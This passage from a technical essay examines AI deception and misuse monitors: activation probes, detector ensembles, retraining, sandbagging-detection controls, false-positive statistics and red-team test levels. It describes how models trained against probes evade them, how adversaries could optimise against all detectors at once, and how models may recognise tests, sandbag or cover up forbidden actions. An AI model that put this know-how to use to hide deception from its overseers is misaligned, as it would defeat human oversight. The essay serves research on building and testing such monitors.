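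Getting past the classifiers also made the model less capable. Two attacks of the kind that had beaten the oldest system lowered Claude Opus 4's score on a test of graduate-level science from 74.2% to 32.3% in one case and 49% in the other. Cunningham and colleagues take the large difference between the two as a warning that other attacks might reduce the model's ability less.

The way an operator connects two monitors matters as much as how different they are. In the last system, the probe scores every exchange and passes about 5.5% of them to the text classifier, and a weighted average of both scores decides. The classifier never sees the other exchanges. A second monitor used this way mainly removes false alarms and can't catch attacks that the first one misses. Suppose the probe fails to pass on 2% of attacks and the second stage misses 10% of the rest. Together they miss 11.8%. If either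 monitor could raise an alarm alone, they would miss 0.2%, assuming independent errors, but the text classifier would have to read every exchange, and all of the probe's 5.5% would count as alarms.

### An ensemble of four detectors

Chaudhary and Barez (2025), in *Beyond Black-Box Obfuscation*, tested a larger ensemble on models with backdoors. Their system, SafetyNet, combines four anomaly detectors trained only on ordinary cases, and it raises an alarm if any one of them does. Two are neural networks that compress their input and try to reconstruct it. The third measures how far a case lies from the average within a linear subspace, and the fourth uses the Mahalanobis distance. In the main tests, the detectors read one layer's attention patterns, which measure how strongly each token draws on the others.

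On the first of two benchmarks, its average accuracy across five models with 3 to 8 billion parameters fell from 98.9% to 89.8% after the researchers trained the models to evade monitors. Most of the fall came from Llama 3 8B, where accuracy dropped from 100% to 69.1%, while accuracy on Llama 2 7B stayed at 99.2%. The reported AUROC remained at 100% for every model, which suggests that the scores still separated harmful cases from harmless ones and that the errors came from the thresholds.

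The adversary never worked against all four detectors at once. It knew that the monitors detect unusual internal patterns, but in the main attack it did not know which detectors were in use. That places it between Levels 1 and 2, although its ability to change the model's weights gave it far more power than a deployed model has. A second attack targeted one type of detector. A model that evaded some detectors often became easier for another to catch. On Llama 3 8B, for example, the accuracy of the linear-subspace detector rose from 34% to 100% under attack.

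Chaudhary and Barez conclude that no scenario exists in which all the detectors fail together. That is true of the attacks they tried, but a Level 4 adversary would include all four detectors' scores in its objective. A shift that lowers one score and raises another would then no longer count as progress. The adversary might still find a compromise that lowers all four.

The tests favour the ensemble in other ways. Every harmful prompt contained the trigger, so a detector that recognised only the trigger would have done just as well. The reported "accuracy" also appears to be recall, the share of harmful cases caught, because two rival detectors scored below 7% on the first benchmark, which is hard to explain if the figure includes harmless cases. On the second benchmark, where SafetyNet averaged 82%, the threshold was half a standard deviation from the average for ordinary cases. If those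 cases follow a bell curve, each detector would flag at least 31% of them. An ensemble that reacts to any one detector would flag more, which is too many for most operators.

Reading activations as well as attention patterns helped. In a comparison on the two Llama models, the ensemble that read attention patterns fell to 78% in one condition on Llama 2, while the one that read activations stayed at 100%. The activation ensemble never fell below 86% on either model. An operator may gain more by reading a second kind of internal signal than by adding another detector for the same signal.

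### What retraining achieves

Chaudhary and Barez also trained a new detector on the attention patterns of a model that had learned to hide. It did nearly as well as the original detector had before the model changed. In the experiments described earlier, newly fitted probes also worked after training had defeated older ones. Retraining the detector once often restores detection, provided that the adversary doesn't get a chance to adapt again.

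If retraining does restore the protection, how much it helps depends on how quickly attackers defeat each new monitor and how quickly the operator replaces it. Suppose an outside attacker needs ten days to get past a new monitor, and the operator needs another twenty to notice and replace it. The monitor then works for a third of the time. That share rises if the operator replaces monitors faster or attacks take longer to find. In Anthropic's tests, the four attacks that fully defeated the oldest system took an average of 27 hours to find, by the testers' own account, while the only one that fully defeated its successor took 100 hours. An operator can replace a monitor on a hosted service, but someone who releases an open-weight model with its monitor can't update the copies others have downloaded.

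To retrain a monitor, an operator needs examples of lies it missed, which are hard to find among the unflagged responses. In the earlier example with 100 lies in a million responses, only one in about 198,000 unflagged responses was a lie, so reading them at random would take far too long. If the operator retrains only on flagged responses, most of the new examples of lies will be of kinds the monitor already catches. For instance, if it flags 90 of 100 blunt denials and 10 of 100 lies of another kind, nine tenths of those examples will be blunt denials.

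A second monitor of a different kind can supply the missing examples. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes one that Anthropic uses against misuse. After each response, Claude receives a short instruction to assess the safety of the conversation. It states whether the request may have been harmful, what kind of harm it involves and how urgently a person should look at it. On Claude Fable 5, self-assessment flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger text classifier flags, and 94% of the high-priority ones, at a 1% false positive rate. These figures do not count misuse that both monitors miss. But since June 2026, self-assessment has revealed large-scale misuse that other methods had missed and helped Anthropic improve its other classifiers. It relies on the model to report honestly, so it offers much less protection when the model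 itself is the adversary.

When an operator replaces a monitor, dropping the old one may let old evasions work again, but keeping it adds false alarms. After ten rounds, ten independent monitors that each flag 1% of honest cases would together flag nearly 10%. To hold the total at 1%, each would have to run at about 0.1%, and lowering the false positive rate that far reduced the recall of Cundy and Gleave's detector from 91% to 68%. Training one new monitor on the examples from all earlier rounds avoids the added false alarms, provided that a single monitor can learn all the examples.

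### Reading somewhere the adversary can't control

Another response is to monitor activations that the adversary has little influence over. As described above, models had less control over their activations in the earlier layers and on the words that carry a statement's content. Against a deployed model, a designer could therefore concentrate on those and test how well models control each candidate direction.

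The early layers could also serve as a check on the later ones. Suppose a probe at layer 20 and a probe at layer 60 normally give similar scores, and the gap between them on honest text has a standard deviation of 1. If a lying model lowers the later score by 3 but can't change the earlier one, a monitor that measures the gap catches 75% of such cases at a 1% false positive rate, even if both scores are below their own thresholds. This works only if the early layer already contains a detectable sign of the lie, and a model may not have settled on a lie that early. The argument rests on experiments with harmless concepts such as bread. The check gives no protection against a training process, which can adjust any layer.

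A monitor can also read activations at a different time. Mitra (2026), in *Closing the Activation-Cone Blind Spot*, proposed a linear probe that reads them on the first few tokens of the model's answer instead of at the end of the prompt. The paper originally reported that the probe caught fixed attacks much more reliably than attacks designed with the probe in mind. But in November 2026, Mitra added a note that errors in the evaluation code leave the paper's experimental results unsupported, so they are not evidence for or against the method.

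The paper's theoretical argument remains that a defence which compares activations at one layer with a harmless reference can't detect an attack whose activations fall within that reference. This is nearly true by definition. According to Mitra, it holds whether the defence checks once or at every token, so reading later activations helps only if the adversary can't make those look harmless too.

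### Monitors that developers use against outside users

Google uses activation probes in user-facing versions of Gemini to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The probes monitor only the user's input. Kramár and colleagues found that earlier designs did badly on long inputs, where averaging across tokens can dilute the signal from a few harmful ones. One of their solutions adds together the highest token scores on each of several learned measures.

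Kramár and colleagues also combined the probe with a language model, but differently from Anthropic. The probe classifies an input alone when its score is very high or very low, and the language model classifies the rest. The combination used Gemini 2.5 Flash on 8% of inputs and had a lower error rate than the language model alone, though the margins of error were wide. Varied monitors can therefore both improve accuracy and save money. However, the researchers state that their techniques do not significantly reduce the success rate of attacks adapted to the monitor.

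In December 2025, Anthropic tried its combination of probe and text classifier on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, and it flagged 0.05% of requests. The LessWrong review *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights of January 2026* concludes from the Google and Anthropic papers that activation probes have become a practical part of the safety infrastructure for leading models. It also notes that both systems address misuse, but not models that learn to evade a probe during reinforcement learning.

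Both probes look for dangerous subject matter, which usually comes from the user's request, and not for dishonesty by the model, so these deployments are not direct evidence about lie detection. They do show that probes can run cheaply on a very large service with few false alarms, and Anthropic's tests show that people who attack such a system for hundreds of hours make slow progress.

### Monitors aimed at the model itself

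Other monitors treat the model as the possible adversary. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes the system the company uses on its internal traffic, where agents might act without authorisation. Activation probes are the lowest layer, followed by a model that reviews what the agents did, an investigative agent, an automated investigation and finally human responders. According to the LessWrong post *Rogue AI agents is surface level monitoring enough*, OpenAI's activation classifiers check every token the model writes and escalate whatever looks concerning.

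OpenAI evaluates the system with recorded incidents, simulated attacks, red-teaming and audits of current traffic. The audits can reveal failures that nobody thought to simulate. The company treats the Level 3 problem, monitoring agents without giving them an incentive to hide, as a separate task. The layers use different kinds of evidence, but as in any sequence of monitors, each later layer depends on what the earlier ones send to it.

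Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) presents probes that detect reward hacking using a direction in activation space found from simple, artificial code examples. The probes generalised well beyond their training data and caught cases that monitors of written reasoning missed.

Reward hacking is much easier to monitor for than rare lies because it is more common. It occurred in 50% to 96% of runs across three leading open models and three common benchmarks. At a rate of 50%, about 99% of the alarms from a monitor with 95% recall and a 1% false positive rate would be correct. When one response in 10,000 was a lie, fewer than 1% of the same monitor's alarms were correct.

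Goodfire proposes using the probes during training, and how they are used will determine how long they keep working. It suggests pausing a run when the model starts to cheat. If paused runs earn less reward, training favours kinds of cheating that the probe misses. It also suggests finding the broken tasks that encourage cheating and repairing them before training continues. Repairing a task removes the opportunity for both detected and undetected cheating, so it creates less pressure to evade the probe.

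*Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) explains why Anthropic's interpretability team now prioritizes work that can improve safety within about 18 months. One reason is that written reasoning is becoming less valuable as evidence, which makes it more urgent to develop and deploy monitors that read activations. The team also needs to find out what models were "thinking" in recent incidents, including attempts to cover up forbidden actions.

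Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also used natural language autoencoders in their pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6. These autoencoders add a kind of variety that another probe can't, because a written description can include a motive that nobody had collected training examples for.

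## How should a claim about a monitor be tested and stated?

Testing whether a monitor works requires first deciding what it is for. Cooney and colleagues' two hopes set very different standards. Under the weak hope, a detector can be useful even if it reacts to something that only accompanies lying, such as general misbehaviour. Under the strong hope, its reading has to support a claim about a particular model's beliefs with at least 95% probability.

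Auditors ultimately want to prevent harm, whatever the model believes. Training could probably also produce a model with a harmful goal it isn't aware of, which no lie detector would find. But a model that carries out a harmful plan across many conversations probably has to know its goal in most of them. Evidence of that knowledge would also help an auditor judge whether a single dangerous action was just a mistake that won't recur.

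For the weak hope, a tester only has to show that a model organism does something harmful and that the monitor helps to catch it. The strong hope also requires evidence of what the organism believes, and a miss rate low enough that an unflagged answer changes the probability that the model is lying. Suppose an auditor starts with a 20% suspicion that a model has goal G. The model denies it, and a monitor with a 1% false positive rate does not flag the denial. If the monitor catches 95% of such lies (95% recall), the suspicion falls to about 1%. At 40% recall, roughly what the best probe managed on hidden goals, it falls only to 13%. To get below 5%, the monitor needs a recall of at least 79% on this particular model's lies. Asking the question twenty times adds little if the monitor misses every denial for the same reason.

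### From a miss rate to a belief

The appendix to Cooney and colleagues' June 2026 paper sketches how an auditor might argue for such a claim. In their example, the auditor wants to show that a model M is less than 5% likely to believe it has the goal of copying itself out of its developer's control. Nobody can check this directly, so the argument relies on a contest between two teams. In outline, it goes like this:

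1. A red team builds models that lie on known occasions.
2. It shows that these models believed the opposite of what they said.
3. A blue team runs its detector on the transcripts and measures the share of lies it misses at an acceptable false positive rate.
4. The models lied as well in the test as they would in deployment.
5. The red team put at least as much pressure on the detector as M's training and deployment do.
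6. The miss rate from the test is therefore a cautious estimate for M, and a clean reading from M is evidence that it lacks the goal.

Verifying what a model believes is circular because the red team can include only lies that some method exposes. The evidence can come from the model's behaviour, internals or training, and collecting it can change the belief. Starting the model's reply with "The answer is" probably doesn't change the belief, but supplying part of the answer might. Using one method to verify the lies and another to detect them doesn't fully remove the circularity. Cooney and colleagues suspect that lies which several methods can expose are also easier for the remaining methods to detect, but they leave open how large this effect is.

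A capable model might also recognise that it is being tested, lie clumsily and save subtler lies for deployment. Cooney and colleagues knew of no direct study of this for lie detectors. They think this behaviour may be easier to prevent than other kinds of deliberate underperformance, because anyone can check whether a lie got past a detector. A red team could therefore train its models to lie as well as they can, but that training might weaken the evidence about what the models believe.

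The largest gap is in how much pressure the detector faces. A red team has far less computing power and data than a leading developer, though training its models directly against the detector might partly make up for this. Cooney and colleagues did not do this, but they call it an important next step. Their measurements therefore support claims only at Level 0.

These assumptions all have to hold. If those about belief, test behaviour and pressure are each 90% likely and independent, there is only a 73% chance that all three are true. For that chance to reach 95%, each would have to be about 98% likely. If any assumption fails, the argument no longer supports the claim that M lacks the goal, though M may still lack it. Cooney and colleagues don't expect anyone to be able to make this argument with high confidence today, and they are unsure whether it will ever be fully satisfactory.

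### A perfect score for the wrong property

A monitor can also pass a test by detecting something other than its target. Soopal, Agrawal and colleagues (2026) give an example in *Stress-Testing Sandbagging Detection Under Adaptive Attack*. They fine-tuned small open models to sandbag, or deliberately underperform, on school-level mathematics problems when the prompt mentioned an audit. The models could still solve many of these problems when the prompt didn't mention an audit.

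A linear probe trained to distinguish one sandbagging model from the original model also distinguished a later version of the sandbagging model from the original, with an AUROC of 1.000 on three new samples of 200 questions. But every sandbagging example came from a model fine-tuned with an adapter (a small set of extra weights added to an otherwise unchanged model), and every honest example came from the original. A probe that detected only the fine-tuning would therefore have scored just as well.

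To check for this, the researchers trained harmless adapters by the same procedure. One used the same prompts as the sandbagging adapter, but with every answer correct. The probe flagged 99.0% of the examples from one harmless model and 99.5% from another, so it had learned to detect fine-tuning.

One possible fix is to train the probe on pairs of models, one sandbagging and the other its harmless twin, but the resulting probe did not transfer to new pairs. Within a single pair, it had an AUROC of 1.000 and at most 1.5% false positives. On three new pairs, its AUROC was 0.158, 0.128 and 0.489, so on two of them it usually ranked the harmless model as more suspicious.

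Soopal and colleagues then trained probes on four pairs at a time and tested them on the fifth. They had decided in advance that the probes needed an AUROC of at least 0.9 and at most 10% false positives on at least four of the five held-out pairs. The probes met both thresholds on one pair, and on two after two more kinds of harmless adapter were added to the training data. Fine-tuning had failed to produce sandbagging in one of the five pairs, so even a good probe might have failed there, but the criterion allowed for one failure.

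One of the harmless adapters changed only the format of its answers when the prompt mentioned an audit. Two of the four probes tested on it still flagged those answers. A probe that passes the simpler control may therefore react to any change that an audit notice causes, whether or not the model is holding back.

The models in these experiments were small, and sandbagging isn't the same as lying, but the control applies to any test that compares a suspect model with a clean one. Cooney and colleagues' hidden-goal tests are less prone to this problem because they compare a fine-tuned model's answers about its secret with the same model's answers about other things. For example, a model trained to assume the user's gender also had to answer questions about the user's age and hair colour, so traces of fine-tuning were present in both the lies and the honest answers.

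A test can also be invalid because the model isn't deceiving during it. Soopal and colleagues had eight further models that sandbagged under the system prompt used to validate them, but not under the different prompt used for the detectors, so a detector that found no sandbagging under the second prompt would have been right. Testers therefore have to confirm that the model deceives under exactly the same conditions in which they score the monitor.

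### How many honest cases does a low false positive rate need?

Operators often set the threshold at the score that 1% of honest cases exceed. With 1,000 honest cases, only ten scores lie above it, and the true false positive rate could plausibly be from 0.5% to 1.8%. The method of setting the threshold also matters. Correcting it for the Apollo probe lowered recall by more than 20 percentage points. Once the threshold is set, the operator needs fresh honest cases to measure the false positive rate, because the rate on the cases used to set the threshold is 1% by construction.

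For very low rates, a simple rule gives the minimum number of cases. If the true false positive rate is p and the cases are independent, the chance of seeing no false alarms in n cases is

(1 − p)ⁿ

If a monitor's false positive rate is p, the probability that it raises no false alarms on n independent honest cases is (1 − p)^n, which is about 5% when p is 3/n. So if a monitor raises no false alarms on n such cases, the 95% upper bound on its false positive rate is about 3/n. Supporting a claim that the rate is below 1% takes about 300 honest cases without an alarm, and supporting a claim that it is below 0.1% takes about 3,000.

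In the earlier example with one lie in 10,000 responses, half of the alarms would be real only if the false positive rate fell to one in 10,500. Showing that the rate is this low takes about 31,500 honest cases with no alarms. A monitor that only just met the target would pass this test one time in 20, and one with a tenth of that false positive rate would pass about three times in four. A single false alarm in n honest cases raises the upper bound on the false positive rate to about 4.7/n, so the test would then need roughly 50,000 cases.

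The cases also have to be independent. The largest Qwen model averages 66 steps per run on BashArena, so 31,500 steps would come from about 477 agent runs. If false alarms cluster within runs, the sample is closer to 477 cases than to 31,500. Finding no false alarms would then show only that fewer than about 0.6% of runs trigger one.

The same arithmetic limits claims about recall, where the shortage is worse. Thousands of lies from one model organism can show how well a monitor works on that organism, but not how often it would fail on other deceptive models. To estimate that failure rate, each organism counts as one case, and Cooney and colleagues trained 13. Even if a detector had worked on all 13, the 95% upper bound on the share of such models it fails on would be 21%, and the organisms aren't independent, because they share seven secrets and two closely related base models. Getting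 the bound below 5% would take about 60 independent organisms with no failures, and the bound would still apply only to models that resemble those organisms.

### What the red team needs at each level

An adversary chooses its lies, so above Level 0 a larger random sample can't replace a serious attempt to defeat the monitor. The game between the two teams is meant to provide that attempt, and the level in the claim determines what the red team receives.

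| Level | What the test needs | What is not enough |
|---|---|---|
| 0, unaware | Lies and honest cases like those in the intended use, with harmlessly fine-tuned models as controls | A high AUROC on one public dataset |
| 1, aware | Models that know someone may read their activations and have a reason to avoid detection | A notice about monitoring, with no incentive to act on it |
| 2, informed | Models that also know the monitor's design, training data and known weaknesses | A general description of probes |
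| 3, feedback | Models trained or selected using the monitor's scores or verdicts, at least as heavily as in the real case, and then tested on new lies | A new score for lies collected before the training |
| 4, full access | A determined search by people who have the parameters of model and monitor, with evidence that the search was strong | Random noise, or an attack designed for another monitor |

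For a claim at Level 3 or 4, the blue team should freeze its monitor before the red team's final attempt. If the blue team moves last, it can retrain the monitor on the red team's latest models, and the result then applies to a monitor that nobody has yet tried to defeat. The blue team also needs a fixed limit on false alarms, or it could win by flagging everything.

An auditing game is harder when the suspects include harmless models. According to Soopal and colleagues, the blue team in a 2025 auditing game by Taylor and colleagues could not reliably distinguish five sandbagging models from harmless ones. One of its methods was to train each suspect further and look for a jump in performance, but this also improved the harmless models' performance. If the game had included only sandbagging models, the team could have mistaken the jump for proof of sandbagging.

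### Was the search strong enough?

When a red team fails to defeat a monitor, either the monitor is good or the red team is weak. Planted weaknesses can help show which. Jung and Szyller made theirs, which they call canaries, by choosing training images that were close to ambiguous for a reference model, giving them a wrong label and training the defended classifier on the result. They then measured how small a change to each image would restore the original label. The canaries made up only 1% or 5% of the training set and left standard robust accuracy largely unchanged, so that metric did not reveal these weak cases.

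Jung and Szyller record how many canaries fail separately from how small a change is enough to make one fail. A claim about a deception monitor should similarly separate how many lies the monitor misses from how far below the threshold they score, because missing a few lies completely is a different problem from scoring many lies just below the threshold.

An auditor could also use canaries to measure how thorough a red team's search is. Suppose the auditor trains a copy of a monitor with 20 narrow kinds of lie labelled as honest, and doesn't tell the red team which ones. The red team finds 18 of these planted blind spots and three that nobody planted. If both kinds are equally easy to find, the copy has only about 3.3 unplanted blind spots, so the search was nearly complete. If the red team instead finds two of the 20 and the same three others, the estimate is about 30, and most of the unplanted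 blind spots are still unknown. Planted blind spots are probably easier to find than unplanted ones, so both estimates are likely to be too low. Jung and Szyller tested only image classifiers, so it is unclear how well this would work for lies.

### How an outside reviewer judged such a claim

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) gives an example of a structured safety argument. Its section on misalignment in high-stakes settings concerns the overall risk from the company's models, and monitoring is one part of the case. The argument has eight numbered claims. One is that a model is very unlikely to have severe misalignment that affects its behaviour everywhere and is unknown to Anthropic. Four supporting claims cover experience with earlier models, experience with deliberately adversarial training, the training of the current models and the results of an alignment assessment.

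Each of these supporting claims is only that such misalignment is "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". Together they can justify "very unlikely" only if they would not all fail for the same reason. For example, a model that recognises tests could have looked safe both in the current assessment and in Anthropic's past experience. The limitations Anthropic lists for the argument include that models may recognise tests more often than it believes and that misalignment may appear only in some contexts.

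The report rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as low. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* notes that the rating rose from "very low" in February.

In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) of METR, an organisation that evaluates advanced AI models, published an outside assessment, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They agreed that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and they put less weight on the safeguards and the alignment training. They found the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would have revealed a higher risk.

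That last doubt applies to any monitor with a clean record. If 90% of misaligned models would pass a test, a pass lowers the probability that a model is misaligned only from 20% to about 18%. METR (2026) had raised a similar concern in March about Anthropic's report on sabotage risk from Claude Opus 4.6. It mainly disagreed with the report about how sensitive the alignment assessment was, because the model's awareness of being tested might have weakened the assessment.

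Jurkovic and colleagues describe the October review as relatively lightweight, and it relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, but the reviewers state that it removed nothing and that their conclusions did not change. Examples missing from the public version led the reviewers to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested. An operator who relies on a published claim about a monitor should therefore ask whether anyone outside the company has seen the cases it missed.

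### Writing the claim down

A useful claim is specific enough for an outsider to refute, and it includes the monitor's worst result as well as its average. It also needs an expiry date, because a monitor can lose its protection without any change to its code. Someone may publish its weaknesses, the developer may use its scores to choose the next model, or users may start to bring different kinds of work. With invented figures, a claim at Level 2 might read:

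> Version 3 of the probe detects false denials of unauthorised actions by release 2.1 of model M, at Level 2. The adversary is the deployed model, which knows the probe's design, training data and known weaknesses and has an incentive to avoid detection, but receives no scores or verdicts. It can choose its words and how it processes them, but cannot change its weights. Nobody has used the probe's scores to train M or to choose between versions of it. The test used 1,200 false denials from 60 organisms built from M, each with a different hidden goal, and 3,000 honest answers, each from a separate conversation in November 2026. The developer fixed the threshold at 2.7 beforehand, using other data. The probe caught 68% of the false denials overall and 31% on the organism where it did worst. It flagged none of the honest answers, so its false positive rate on such conversations is below 0.1%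 with 95% confidence. It flagged no more than 1% of the honest answers from any of six harmlessly fine-tuned copies of M. The claim does not cover goals that are active only in some contexts. It expires on 1 June 2027, or as soon as anyone changes M's weights, uses the probe's scores in training or selection, or reveals them to M or its users.
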